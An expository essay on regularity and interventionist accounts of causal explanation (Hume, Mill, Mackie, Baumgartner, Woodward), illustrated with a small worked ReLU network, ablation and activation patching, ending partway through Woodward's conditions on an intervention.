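# Interventionist and regularity accounts of causal explanation across levels of description, with their application to neural networks

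## Causal explanation, levels of description and an example network

A causal explanation accounts for an event by identifying its causes. Philosophers disagree about what makes one thing a cause of another. According to regularity accounts, causation consists in lawful patterns among types of event, while according to interventionist accounts, a cause is something whose manipulation would change the effect. A second difficulty arises on either account, because most systems have several true descriptions, some in terms of small physical parts and others in terms of larger structures or functions, and the candidate causes differ from one description to another. Psychologists and neuroscientists have long argued about this problem in brains. It now also arises for artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, which researchers can examine far more closely.

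A small network receives four numbers, each 0 or 1, in two pairs. Its task is to determine whether the pairs stand in the same relation, which they do if the numbers match in both pairs or in neither. Given 1, 0, 0, 0, the network correctly outputs "different relation". One could explain this output by the value of a single unit, the smallest component of a network that takes a numerical value: the unit had the value 1, and if it had been 0, the output would have been "same relation". One could also describe a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections, whose parts measure the difference within each pair and then compare the two differences. Or one could say that the network's internal state marked the first pair as mismatched and the second as matching. This last explanation uses a task-level concept, a variable that researchers take from a description of the task and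 attribute to the network's internal states.

All three statements are true, but each is a causal explanation only if it identifies something the output depended on, rather than something that merely accompanied it. The two accounts define this dependence differently. It is also unclear whether all three statements can name causes of the same output, or whether only the units cause it and the other two descriptions summarise what the units do.

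### Events and patterns

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) covers theories about explanations of why or how a phenomenon occurs, not explanations of what something is. The phenomenon may be a single event, such as the network's output on one occasion, or a pattern, such as the output being "different relation" whenever exactly one pair is alike.

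Causal claims divide similarly into token and type claims. A token claim links particular occurrences (this unit's activity caused this output), while a type claim is general (activity in this unit causes outputs of this kind). Philosophers also call token causation "singular" or "actual" causation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, counterfactual theories, which analyse causation in terms of what would have happened otherwise, dealt only with token claims from the 1970s until the start of this century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* also distinguishes claims about occurrences, such as droughts and car crashes, from claims about variables. For example, the claim that novocaine affects sensation relates two variables without fixing the value of either.

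The difference between event and pattern also arises in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two lines of work on circuits. Some researchers look for the circuit behind a model's response to one prompt. Others look for the circuit behind a capability, which they define by a dataset of inputs, and average each component's importance over that dataset. A component that decides the output on only a few inputs can have a low average and be left out of the circuit, so a good explanation of the pattern may omit a cause of the event.

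### The network and its task

The example network comes from Geiger, Harding and Icard's *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). The psychologist David Premack introduced a version of its task in 1983 to test whether an animal can recognise a relation between relations. Humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, while pigeons and most other species tested have not.

The inputs are x1, x2, x3 and x4, each 0 or 1. Every later unit computes a weighted sum of units in the layer before it and then applies the function ReLU(n) = max(0, n), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. The resulting value is the unit's activation. The first layer has four units:

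- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4) and h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

At most one of h1 and h2 is positive on any input, so their sum, a = h1 + h2, is the size of the difference within the first pair. Likewise b = h3 + h4 is the difference within the second pair. The letters a and b are shorthand and do not stand for further units. The second layer and the output unit are:

- g1 = ReLU(a − b), g2 = ReLU(b − a), g3 = a and g4 = b
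- y = ReLU(g1 + g2 − 0.99g3 − 0.99g4)

The answer is "same relation" when y = 0 and "different relation" when y is positive.

On the input (1,1,0,0), both pairs are alike. All four first-layer units are 0, so every later unit is 0 too, and the answer is "same relation". On (1,0,0,0), the first pair is unlike, so h1 = 1 and a = 1, while b is 0. Then g1 = 1 and g3 = 1, so y = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. The output is positive, so the answer is "different relation". The table adds a case in which both pairs are unlike.

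| Input | h1, h2, h3, h4 | a, b | g1, g2, g3, g4 | Sum before the last ReLU | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,0,0) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | same relation |
| (1,0,0,0) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | different relation |
| (1,0,1,0) | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1.98 | 0 | same relation |

The last two weights have to be negative. At least one text version of the paper gives them as +0.99, but then the input (1,0,1,0) would yield y = 1.98 and a wrong answer. Geiger, Harding and Icard simplified the example from a larger network in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), where the output formula also subtracts the two within-pair differences, each multiplied by a number slightly below 1. If the multiplier were exactly 1, y would be 0 on every input.

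The task-level description is much shorter. Let B1 be 1 if x1 = x2 and 0 otherwise, and let B2 be 1 if x3 = x4 and 0 otherwise. The answer, C, is 1 ("same relation") if B1 = B2 and 0 otherwise. For (1,1,0,0), B1 and B2 are both 1, so C = 1. For (1,0,0,0), B1 = 0 and B2 = 1, so C = 0. Someone who had never seen the network could write this procedure, and psychologists might propose it to explain how a child succeeds at the task. In the network, B1 corresponds to h1 and h2 taken together, whose activations are equal when x1 = x2 and unequal otherwise. B2 corresponds to h3 and h4 in the same way. Geiger and colleagues show that the two descriptions match in a precise formal sense.

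### Causal models and interventions

The network and the task-level description are both causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from the values of its direct causes. The network has thirteen variables (four inputs, eight units in the two middle layers, and y), and the task-level model has seven. Running a model means setting the inputs and computing the other values in order.

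An intervention is a change to one variable that breaks its dependence on its usual causes and influences the effect only through that variable. In a causal model, this means replacing the variable's function with a constant. Suppose the input is (1,1,1,0), so that B1 = 1, B2 = 0 and C = 0. Setting B2 to 1 cuts its link to x3 and x4 and changes C to 1, while the inputs stay the same.

One of the two main ways researchers intervene on networks is ablation, in which they replace an activation with zero or with an average value. Setting h1 to 0 on the input (1,0,0,0) gives a = 0 and y = 0, so the answer flips to "same relation". But the average of h1 over all sixteen possible inputs is 0.25, and setting h1 to that value gives y = 0.0025, which is still positive, so the answer does not change. Two standard ablations of the same unit on the same input thus lead to opposite conclusions about whether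 the unit mattered to the answer. The problem also arises outside toy cases. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point to evidence that the results of such experiments vary with the replacement values and the measure of behaviour, and conclude that researchers should treat these choices as part of the evidence.

In the other method, the interchange intervention (also known as activation patching), the experimenter runs the network on a base input but gives some components the activations they have on a source input. With (1,1,0,0) as the base and (1,0,0,0) as the source, copying h1 and h2 sets them to 1 and 0. Then a = 1, y = 0.01, and the answer becomes "different relation", even though the items within each pair of the base input are alike. Fixing B1 at 0 in the task-level model has the same result. Unlike the average 0.25, every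 copied value is one the component takes on some real input.

### Levels of description

A level of description is a choice of variables for describing a system. The levels that matter for networks are units, circuits and task-level concepts. They resemble the neuroscientist David Marr's division between a system's physical implementation, its algorithm and the problem it solves. Interpretability researchers don't all use the same levels. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), for example, uses three levels of abstraction: circuits, representations and interpretations.

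Even the lowest level of description requires a choice about what counts as a unit. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a unit as any part of a network that yields a single number and can have a meaning of its own, which includes weighted combinations of neurons as well as single neurons. This wider definition is useful because a single neuron in a large network often responds to several unrelated concepts, while a combination may respond to just one.

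Philosophers disagree about how much low-level detail an explanation needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the disagreement with the Hodgkin–Huxley model of the electrical pulse in a nerve cell. The model includes the opening and closing of channels in the cell membrane but omits the molecular machinery that opens and closes them. The philosopher Carl Craver considers the model deficient for this reason and calls it a "mechanism sketch". His critics reply that leaving out detail can improve an explanation, or at least make it no worse.

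The answer depends partly on what one wants to explain. Most facts about an impact are irrelevant to whether a window shattered, but many are relevant to exactly how it shattered. Similarly, in the example network on (1,0,0,0), setting g3 to 0 raises y from 0.01 to 1 but leaves the answer at "different relation". The activation of g3 therefore belongs in an explanation of why y was 0.01 but can be left out of an explanation of why the answer was "different relation".

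The relation between the levels is called supervenience. A set of properties A supervenes on a set B if, in the slogan from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience*, "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference". In the network, B1 supervenes on h1 and h2 because whether the first pair counts as alike cannot change unless at least one of the two activations changes. The activations do not supervene on B1, since they can change from (1,0) to (0,1) while B1 remains 0. According to the entry on supervenience in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, supervenience constrains how properties vary together but does not explain why the constraint holds. For example, the area of a circle and its radius supervene on each other, but they cannot each determine the other. So B1 may supervene on the units whether or not it causes anything.

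The two states (1,0) and (0,1) are also a small example of multiple realisation, in which any of several different lower-level states can realise the same higher-level state. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, gives the example of memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans and on quite different structures, the mushroom bodies, in bees. The realisers must differ in a relevant way, and sceptics have challenged several famous cases on this ground. In one, experimenters redirected the optic nerves of ferrets to the auditory cortex. The animals could still see, but only poorly, and the rewired cortex had developed some of the anatomy of a normal visual cortex. One might similarly object that h1 and h2 are mirror images and barely differ. Larger networks provide less trivial candidates. Hu and colleagues cite findings that a circuit's algorithm can stay much the same during training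 and across models of different sizes, while the components that carry it out change.

### Circuits, large and small

The circuit that explains the example network's answers consists of the inputs, h1 to h4, g1, g2 and y, but not g3 or g4. Setting both g3 and g4 to 0 makes y the difference between a and b, and all sixteen answers are correct. Setting both to their average value of 0.5 leaves every value of y unchanged.

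Circuits in language models are larger, but the same three kinds of explanation apply to them. Suppose a model reads the sequence A B C A B and predicts C. Barez and colleagues describe how this works in a small model built from attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text. One head copies information about each item to the position after it, so the position of C also holds information about the first B. A later head, called the induction head, uses this information to find C when B appears again. One can explain the prediction by the induction head, by the circuit of two heads, or by the rule that the model finds the previous occurrence of the current item and repeats what followed it. The induction head is larger than a unit in the sense above, but it plays the same role in the explanation, as a single part of the model, and it would not be enough to produce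 the prediction without the earlier head.

Explanations at different levels need not agree so well. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared two kinds of circuit in language models, one made of large components and the other of individual neurons. The large components recurred from one example of a task to the next, but ablating the circuit for one task damaged an unrelated task about as much as ablating that task's own circuit did. Ablating a task's own neuron circuit damaged the task far more than ablating any other task's did, but only a small part of each example's circuit recurred across examples. A researcher who studied only the large components would therefore have reached a different view of how the model performs the task from one who studied only the neurons. This supports the advice of Hu and colleagues to treat the choice of level as a hypothesis to test rather than as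 a starting assumption.

### Why neural networks suit the debate

Geiger and colleagues begin with a thought experiment in which scientists can record brain activity at any level of detail and alter it with unlimited precision. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists, among them Hilary Putnam, Jerry Fodor and Marr, have argued that a good explanation of thought might still be far off. This scenario is remote for brains, but researchers are often in this position already with artificial networks. They can record and set every state, limited only by the available computing power.

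This makes networks a demanding test for theories of causal explanation. Anyone can find every regularity in the example network's ordinary behaviour by running it on all sixteen inputs, and can then fix any unit at any value to see what follows. If a regularity theorist and an interventionist still disagree about what caused an output, missing data cannot be the reason. No one can run every input or try every intervention in a large language model, so claims about such models rest on samples of both. Barez and colleagues also note that most current methods trace the circuit behind a single word or word fragment of output, not a long response.

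## Regularity accounts: causes as lawful patterns

On a regularity account, causation in the example network is just the patterns in its behaviour. When h1 becomes active and the network answers "different relation", the only connection between the two events is that they fit a pattern that holds without exception.

People observe one event and then another, but they do not observe a power that passes between them, so a theory without such powers has less to defend. Regularity accounts also explain how people discover causes, since the order and repetition of events can be observed. They explain why causal knowledge is useful for prediction, since someone who knows the pattern can infer the effect from the cause. Social scientists rely on a method with the same roots, Qualitative Comparative Analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that suffice for an outcome. Researchers have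 used it in hundreds of studies (Baumgartner and Falk, *Boolean Difference-Making*, 2023).

### Hume's three conditions

The best-known version goes back to David Hume, although scholars disagree about whether Hume held exactly this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021), an event c is a cause of an event e on the Humean theory if and only if it meets three conditions:

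- Priority: c happens before e.
- Contiguity: c is next to e in space and time, or a chain of neighbouring events links them.
- Constant conjunction: an event like e follows every event like c.

In *Causation*, Fenton-Glynn uses a scene from *Saving Private Ryan* to show why constant conjunction matters. Captain Miller fires a pistol at a tank just as a bomb from an aircraft blows it up. The bullet hits immediately before the explosion and right next to it. But Miller had already hit the tank five times without it exploding, so events like the impact are not always followed by events like the explosion, and the impact does not count as a cause.

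People tend to feel that a cause makes its effect happen. Hume traced this feeling to habit. After seeing many events of one type precede events of another, people come to expect the second when they see the first. For Hume, the necessity is in the observer, though the pattern would exist even if no one observed it.

The regularity theory counts too many sequences as causal. For example, a cock crows before every sunrise without causing it. The theory also seems to exclude causes that act only once. A giant meteor presumably caused the extinction of the dinosaurs, but no later meteor can do the same because the dinosaurs are already gone. Even if there were a second case, it is hard to see why events far away should determine whether this meteor caused this extinction. A question about similarity underlies both problems, since the theory needs some standard for when one event is "like" another.

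Constant conjunction is also too strict for ordinary causes. In the example network, h1 is active on both (1,0,0,0), where the answer is "different relation", and (1,0,1,0), where the answer is "same relation". So h1's activity is not constantly conjoined with either answer.

### Mill's factors and the laws of nature

John Stuart Mill dealt with this difficulty in 1843 by taking the real cause to be a whole combination of circumstances. In his example, a person eats a dish and dies, though others could eat the same dish and live. Death follows invariably only when the meal combines with other circumstances, such as a particular bodily constitution. The combination includes positive factors, which must be present, and negative factors, which must be absent. For the network on (1,0,0,0), the combination is the activity of h1 together with the inactivity of h3 and h4, and "different relation"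 follows whenever this combination occurs.

In everyday speech, people call one member of the combination "the cause" and treat the rest as conditions. Mill thought they usually pick an event, such as the meal, over a standing state, such as an allergy. The legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré later argued that people pick whatever is abnormal. Fenton-Glynn gives their example of a factory that keeps oxygen out of part of a manufacturing process. If a fire breaks out there, people may well call the presence of oxygen the cause. On either explanation, the choice reflects the speaker's interests and does not change the underlying pattern.

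Mill also required the pattern to be a law of nature. This requirement is meant to exclude the cock and accidental regularities, such as one that Fenton-Glynn invents. Suppose only one atom of a certain isotope ever exists, and it decays next to Abraham Lincoln just before the Gettysburg Address. Then a famous speech follows every decay of that isotope, but no one would call the decay a cause of the speech.

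Regularity theorists have to distinguish laws from accidents by features of the regularities themselves, because they cannot appeal to a deeper necessity that enforces the laws. Mill proposed that the laws are the most general regularities, from which the others follow. Frank Ramsey and David Lewis developed this into the best-system account, which compares the true deductive systems that could organise the facts of the world. A system is simple if it has few axioms and strong if it entails many truths, and making it stronger often makes it less simple. A list of the network's sixteen inputs and answers is strong but long, whereas the statement that the network only ever gives two answers is short but uninformative. The rule that the answer is "same relation" exactly when B1 = B2 is both short and informative. On Lewis's definition, a contingent generalisation is a law if and only if it belongs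 to every true system that achieves the best combination of simplicity and strength. The regularity about the isotope would add an axiom and almost no information, so it is not a law.

Lewis's best-system account makes laws somewhat less objective. The regularities hold whatever anyone thinks, but which of them are laws depends partly on standards of simplicity, which seem to reflect how people like to organise knowledge. It also depends on the categories used to state them, because a sufficiently contrived category can make almost any regularity look simple. Lewis responded by assuming that some properties are natural and treating their naturalness as basic. Philosophers also dispute whether generalisations in biology or psychology can be laws in this sense.

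### Covering-law explanation

If causes are instances of laws, one can explain an event by showing that it had to happen given the laws. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) turned this idea into a model of explanation. Its opening example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water, where the mercury first drops and then rises quickly. The explanation combines antecedent conditions with general laws. The antecedent conditions are that the thermometer is a glass tube partly full of mercury and that it is in hot water. The general laws are that glass and mercury expand when heated, that mercury expands considerably more, and that glass conducts heat slowly. The glass therefore warms and expands first, which makes more room for the mercury, so the mercury drops. Once the heat reaches the mercury, it expands more than the glass did and rises.

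A covering-law explanation must meet four requirements. The description of the event must follow logically from premises that state conditions and laws, the deduction must need at least one of the laws, and the premises must be both testable and true. The same argument would have been a prediction if given before the event, and Hempel and Oppenheim thought explanations were important because of this predictive force. By this standard, "the car overturned because a tyre blew out" is at best a fragment of an explanation, since no one could have predicted the accident from the blowout alone. Laws can be explained in the same way, as when Galileo's law of falling bodies is deduced from Newton's laws and the mass and radius of the Earth.

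Hempel and Oppenheim added that the antecedent conditions may be said jointly to cause the event. This gives regularity theorists a better reply about singular causes. The meteor's impact and its circumstances can together count as the cause of the dinosaurs' extinction if they fall under general laws, perhaps about heat, dust and what animals need to survive, even if that exact combination occurred only once. But no one can state the full set of laws and conditions, so in practice regularity theorists assume that they exist without showing it.

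A more damaging objection concerns a flagpole. Suppose the pole is 10 metres high and the sun stands at 45 degrees. Since light travels in straight lines, the shadow must be 10 metres long, and this deduction explains its length. But one can equally deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length, the sun's angle and the same law. The second argument meets all four requirements, yet the shadow does not explain the pole's height. Sylvain Bromberger published the original version of the case, which concerns a tower, in 1966.

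Hempel later restricted causal explanation to laws of succession, which connect earlier states with later ones. This excluded laws of coexistence, such as the law connecting a pendulum's length l with its period, T = 2π√(l/g), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the law about the flagpole is also a law of coexistence, the restriction rules out the good explanation along with the bad one. Laws of succession do not always give the right direction of explanation either, because one can often use them to deduce an earlier event from a later one. Hempel could have added that causes must precede their effects but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he did not define causation in this way, presumably because he was not interested in analysing it.

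### Mackie's INUS conditions

Mill's theory makes the whole combination the cause, but people usually want to know whether one particular factor was a cause. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, gave the standard answer. A house catches fire, and experts conclude that a short circuit was responsible. They do not mean that the short circuit was necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could also have started one. They do not mean that it was sufficient either, since without flammable material nearby nothing would have burned. In a simplified form, the pattern behind their claim is:

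(C1 and C2) or D1 if and only if E

E is the fire and C1 is the short circuit. C2 is everything else the short circuit needed to cause the fire, such as flammable material and the absence of a sprinkler. D1 is another complete set of conditions for a fire, such as an arsonist with petrol and a supply of oxygen. C1 alone is insufficient for E, but it is a non-redundant part of the combination "C1 and C2", because C2 alone would not have led to a fire. The combination is sufficient for E but unnecessary, because D1 would also be sufficient. This makes C1 an INUS condition, named after the initials of insufficient, non-redundant, unnecessary and sufficient.

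When the experts name the short circuit as the cause, Mackie takes them to imply that it was at least an INUS condition of the fire, that it occurred, that C2 was also present, and that no other complete set of conditions was present. "At least" covers simpler cases, such as a factor that is sufficient alone. If two complete sets occur together, as when lightning and a cigarette set fire to the same straw, the fire is overdetermined. Mackie thought that the ordinary concept of a cause gives no clear answer in such cases.

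All of this is relative to what Mackie calls a causal field, the background that an inquiry holds constant. The virus is a good answer to "What causes influenza?" if the question is about people in general. If the question is why only some of the people exposed to the virus fall ill, the virus is part of the field and cannot be the answer. The field also keeps the list of conditions manageable. Strictly speaking, the house would not have burned if a nuclear explosion had destroyed the Earth a moment earlier, but the experts were not considering that possibility.

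The experts do not have to know what C2 and D1 contain, because they claim only that some such conditions exist. This makes Mackie's theory a more realistic account of causal knowledge than one that demands complete laws. Most people know that sweets cause tooth decay, but hardly anyone could list the other conditions. The idea has also influenced law, where Richard Wright developed a similar test for identifying causes.

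The theory fits the example network well. With the inputs limited to 0 and 1 and the network intact as the causal field, the answer is "different relation" if and only if one of the following holds:

- h1 is active, and h3 and h4 are not
- h2 is active, and h3 and h4 are not
- h3 is active, and h1 and h2 are not
- h4 is active, and h1 and h2 are not

The activity of h1 is therefore an INUS condition of the answer "different relation". On (1,0,0,0), the rest of its combination is also present and none of the other three combinations is, so h1's activity counts as the cause.

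### The Manchester hooters

Mackie himself gave a counterexample to this theory, adapted from Bertrand Russell. At five o'clock the factory hooters sound in Manchester, and a moment later workers in London go home. Both events happen because it is five o'clock, so the hooters do not cause the Londoners to leave.

A simplified version shows what goes wrong. Let F stand for five o'clock, M for the sounding of the Manchester hooters and L for the London workers' leaving. Suppose that the hooters also sound when engineers test them (T), and that the Londoners also leave when there is a fire drill (R). Then M occurs if and only if F or T does, and L occurs if and only if F or R does. If the hooters sound and no one is testing them, it must be five o'clock, and so the Londoners leave. "M and not T" is therefore sufficient for L. Neither part is sufficient without the other, which makes M an INUS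 condition of L. On an ordinary day, when "M and not T" is actually present, M also meets Mackie's other requirements for a cause, at least as his critics read them.

Mackie concluded that the regularity theory was at best incomplete and needed a notion of causal priority. As a first approximation, he proposed that an agent could have prevented an effect by preventing its cause. Silencing the Manchester hooters would not keep anyone at work in London, so by this test the hooters do not cause the London workers to leave. This is close to an interventionist account, but Mackie wanted a definition that did not mention agents, and he was not satisfied with the one he reached.

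In 2001, Gerd Graßhoff and Michael May found a solution that uses only regularities. Mackie had removed superfluous members from each sufficient combination, but not superfluous combinations from the list of alternatives. Graßhoff and May required both. A combination is minimally sufficient if it guarantees the effect, but would not if any one of its members were removed. A list of alternatives is minimally necessary if the effect never occurs without at least one of them, but could if any one were removed from the list. For the London workers, the full list is "(M and not T) or F or R". The table shows why only one of the three entries can be removed.

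| Occasion | F | T | R | M | L | M and not T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary five o'clock | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A hooter test at noon | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A London fire drill at noon | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A hooter test at five o'clock | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

R has to stay on the list because the Londoners leave during the fire drill at noon, when neither of the other entries holds. F has to stay because of the test at five o'clock. But "M and not T" can come off the list, since F or R holds every time the Londoners leave. The minimally necessary list is therefore "F or R", and the hooters no longer count as a cause.

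The same procedure rules out accidental regularities. In *A Regularity Theoretic Approach to Actual Causation* (2013), the philosopher Michael Baumgartner imagined that a wireless operator on the *Titanic* lit a cigar for the only time in his life just before the ship struck the iceberg. Every event of that type is then followed by a shipwreck. But every such event also goes with a collision with an iceberg, whereas most collisions with icebergs involve no such cigar. The collision accounts for everything the cigar does and more, so the procedure removes the cigar. Minimisation thus replaces much of Mill's appeal to laws with plain statements about what happens.

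This answer depends on irregularities in the world, such as someone testing the hooters at five o'clock. If that never happened, "M and not T" would hold on exactly the same occasions as F. The list "(M and not T) or R" would then be as short and as complete as "F or R", and we could not rule out the hooters as a cause from the regularities alone.

### Non-redundancy as the set of factors grows

Redundancy also depends on which factors one considers. An investigator who knew about the hooters, the tests and the fire drills but had never thought of the time of day would find "M and not T" indispensable. It becomes redundant only when F is added to the set. Baumgartner therefore requires permanence. A factor is a cause of a type of effect only if it is non-redundant for that effect and remains so in every suitable enlargement of the set of factors. An enlargement is unsuitable if it introduces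 factors that stand in a closer relation than causation, such as supervenience, so B1 could not be in the same set as h1 and h2. Because permanence is a claim about every suitable enlargement, observation can support it but never fully establish it.

The example network contains a false cause like the hooter. On the sixteen ordinary inputs, the answer is "different relation" if and only if exactly one of g3 and g4 is active, so "g3 and not g4" is a minimally sufficient condition of that answer and belongs to a minimally necessary list. But g3 enters the output's sum with a negative weight, so its activity can only push the answer towards "same relation". It accompanies "different relation" because the units that activate g3 also activate g1 when the second pair is alike. Adding the other units to the set does not reveal the false cause, since on ordinary inputs g1 is active exactly when g3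 is active and g4 is not.

Runs in which someone sets g3 by hand do expose it, and they play the same role as the hooter test at five o'clock. If one holds g3 at 0 on (1,0,0,0), the answer is still "different relation", although neither g3 nor g4 is active. If one holds g3 at 1 on (1,1,0,0), exactly one of the two is active, but the answer is "same relation". A regularity theorist can treat these runs as further entries in the pattern, but only if they actually occur. On the view that Baumgartner and Falk adopt, a combination of factors is possible only if it occurs at some time in the actual world. If no one ever set g3 by hand and no fault ever disturbed it, the theory could not rule out that g3's activity helped to cause the answer.

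Causation is also extrinsic on this view, because whether one event caused another depends on what happens elsewhere to events of the same types. Many philosophers find this hard to accept, and it is the part of the objection about singular causes that the modern theories do not remove. Baumgartner replies that counterfactual theories do not make causation intrinsic either, and that a theory's simple handling of the difficult cases is a reason to reconsider the intuition that causation is intrinsic.

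### The direction of causation

"If and only if" is symmetric, so a regularity theorist has to explain why the short circuit caused the fire and not the reverse. Hume answered that causes come before their effects. But if this is true by definition, then causation backwards in time is impossible by definition, and no one can use causation to explain the direction of time.

Baumgartner tries to derive the direction of causation from the regularities themselves. A short circuit in the right circumstances is sufficient for a fire, but a fire is not sufficient for a short circuit, since an arsonist could have started it. The fire implies only that one of its possible causes occurred. This approach works only if every effect has at least two alternative causes, which seems a safe assumption about the actual world.

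Baumgartner and Falk discovered that the assumption is not enough. In their example, a city has power if and only if either its wind farm is working and there is wind, or its nuclear plant is working. An alarm sounds if and only if the wind farm or the nuclear plant is out of order. It follows that the nuclear plant is working if and only if either the city has power while the wind farm is out of order, or the alarm is silent. This third regularity has no redundant parts, so earlier theories implied that the city's power supply is a cause of the nuclear plant's working. When Baumgartner and Falk generated causal structures at random, the same problem arose in about 35 per cent of them.

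Their remedy is to minimise the whole set of regularities as well as each one. The regularity about the nuclear plant follows from the other two, so it is redundant and has no causal meaning. Neither of the other two is redundant, because neither follows from the remaining pair. This makes the account holistic. Whether a regularity is redundant depends on the complete structure it belongs to, so one can no longer find the causes of a single effect by studying that effect alone.

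Even this does not settle every case. In the network's task-level description, C is 1 if and only if B1 = B2. Equally, B1 is 1 if and only if B2 = C, and B2 is 1 if and only if B1 = C. The three statements are logically equivalent, so any one makes the other two redundant, and the pattern gives no reason to prefer the one in which C is the effect. Adding the inputs does not help, because the answer and any three inputs determine the fourth. The flagpole case has the same form, since any two of the pole's height, the sun's angle and the shadow's length determine the third.

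Some irregularity again breaks the tie. On a cloudy day there is no shadow, and its absence reveals nothing about the height of the pole. Likewise, if a fault sometimes forced the network to answer "same relation", no one could infer the inputs from the answer. Baumgartner and Falk assume that such factors always exist. Under their principle of causal uniqueness, every complete pattern of facts corresponds to exactly one causal structure. They offer this principle as a precondition for applying the theory. They also restrict the theory to deterministic causation, so if some processes are irreducibly random, those need a different account.

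### Reduction or coverage

Andreas and Günther (2024), in *A Regularity Theory of Causation*, wanted a theory that also gives the right result where an effect has only one possible cause. They accept Baumgartner's non-redundant regularities but keep only the direct ones, which do not skip an intermediate step. They then ask whether one can infer the effect from the cause by reasoning only from causes to effects. To test M, for instance, one assumes that the hooters sounded and deletes the regularity that states what makes them sound. Without that regularity, one can no longer infer from the hooters that it is five o'clock, and so cannot infer what the Londoners do. The procedure resembles an intervention, except that it assumes only what actually happened.

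Andreas and Günther also require a cause to deviate from some norm. With this addition, their theory matches common judgements in a wide range of cases, including omissions such as a failure to water a plant. But it makes norms part of the definition of a cause, whereas Mill and Lewis treated selecting a notable cause from among the conditions as a separate matter.

Forward inference requires the regularities to have a direction already. This leads to a dilemma that Andreas and Günther raised against Baumgartner in 2024 and that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also applies to their own theory. A reductive theory explains causation entirely in non-causal terms. To remain reductive, the theory has to get the direction of a simple regularity such as "D if and only if C" by adding factors until an alternative cause appears. But the standard test cases are small, and applying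 the theory to them requires assuming that their descriptions are complete. Otherwise a further factor might change the result. For example, what looks like two causes acting together could turn out to be preemption, in which one cause produces the effect and keeps a backup from doing so. If the description is complete, however, there are no factors left to add, so the theory cannot both be reductive and cover the standard cases.

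Baumgartner can reply that a theory of causation in the actual world need not cover toy worlds, since real causes are never so few. This is reasonable for house fires but less so for neural networks, which can be small, closed and fully described. For the example network, the simplest remedy is to return to Hume and use temporal order to determine the direction of causation. The layers compute in order, starting from the inputs, so this rules out the output as a cause of the inputs, but it does not rule out g3 as a cause of the output, because the network computes g3 at the same step as g1 and before the output.

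## Interventionist accounts: causes as means of changing effects

A regularity theorist can rule out g3's activity as a cause of the answer "different relation" only if someone has set g3 by hand or a fault has disturbed it. On an interventionist account, g3's activity is not a cause if activating g3 would never change the answer to "different relation", whether or not anyone tries it.

### From possible worlds to manipulations

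Hume already had the idea that a cause makes a difference. After defining causes by constant conjunction, he added that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed", as though this were the same definition. In 1973, David Lewis developed this second definition into a separate theory. For two distinct events that both occurred, e causally depends on c if and only if e would not have occurred without c. Lewis evaluated such counterfactuals by comparing possible worlds, or complete ways things could have been. The dependence holds if some world with neither c nor e is more similar to the actual world than any world with e but without c. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most similar world usually matches ours until just before c, when a small "miracle", a local violation of the laws, prevents c. Because this keeps the past fixed, it rules out reasoning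 backwards from effects to causes, such as "if the barometer had not fallen, the pressure would not have fallen, so there would have been no storm". Lewis counted c as a cause of e if a chain of such dependences leads from c to e.

Interventionists also use counterfactuals, but they evaluate them by specifying a way of changing the cause and asking what would happen to the effect, rather than by comparing worlds. The two methods sometimes disagree. On (1,0,0,0), h1 is 1 and the answer is "different relation". Lewis's method makes it true that if h1 were either 0 or 1, the answer would be "different relation", because h1 is in fact 1 and the actual world is more similar to itself than any other world is. An interventionist would call the claim false, because it must hold however its first part is made true, and setting h1 to 0 changes the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation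 and Manipulability* gives a similar case and favours the interventionist answer. It also suggests that Lewis's standards of similarity work as well as they do because they pick out roughly the relationships that people could use to control things.

### Conditions on an intervention

Older theories of this kind relied on human agency. In 1993, Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed that A is a cause of B if and only if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. This definition is hard to apply to causes that no one can manipulate, such as the friction between continental plates that led to the 1989 San Francisco earthquake. A free act can also regularly precede an event without causing it. An experimenter who watches the atmospheric pressure might freely choose to turn a barometer's needle down whenever the pressure falls. Storms would tend to follow, but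 the needle would not cause them.

The philosopher James Woodward instead described the right kind of manipulation by its causes and effects, without mentioning agents, so that a natural process can also qualify. Strandin's *Taking Control* (2020), a study of manipulation in theories of causation, quotes the conditions from Woodward's book *Making Things Happen* (2003). A variable I is an intervention variable for X with respect to Y if and only if it meets all four:

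- Cause: I causes X.
- Switch: for certain values of I, X stops depending on its other causes and depends only on I.
- Route: every causal path from I to Y goes through X.
- Independence: I does not correlate with any cause of Y that lies on a path that does not go through X.

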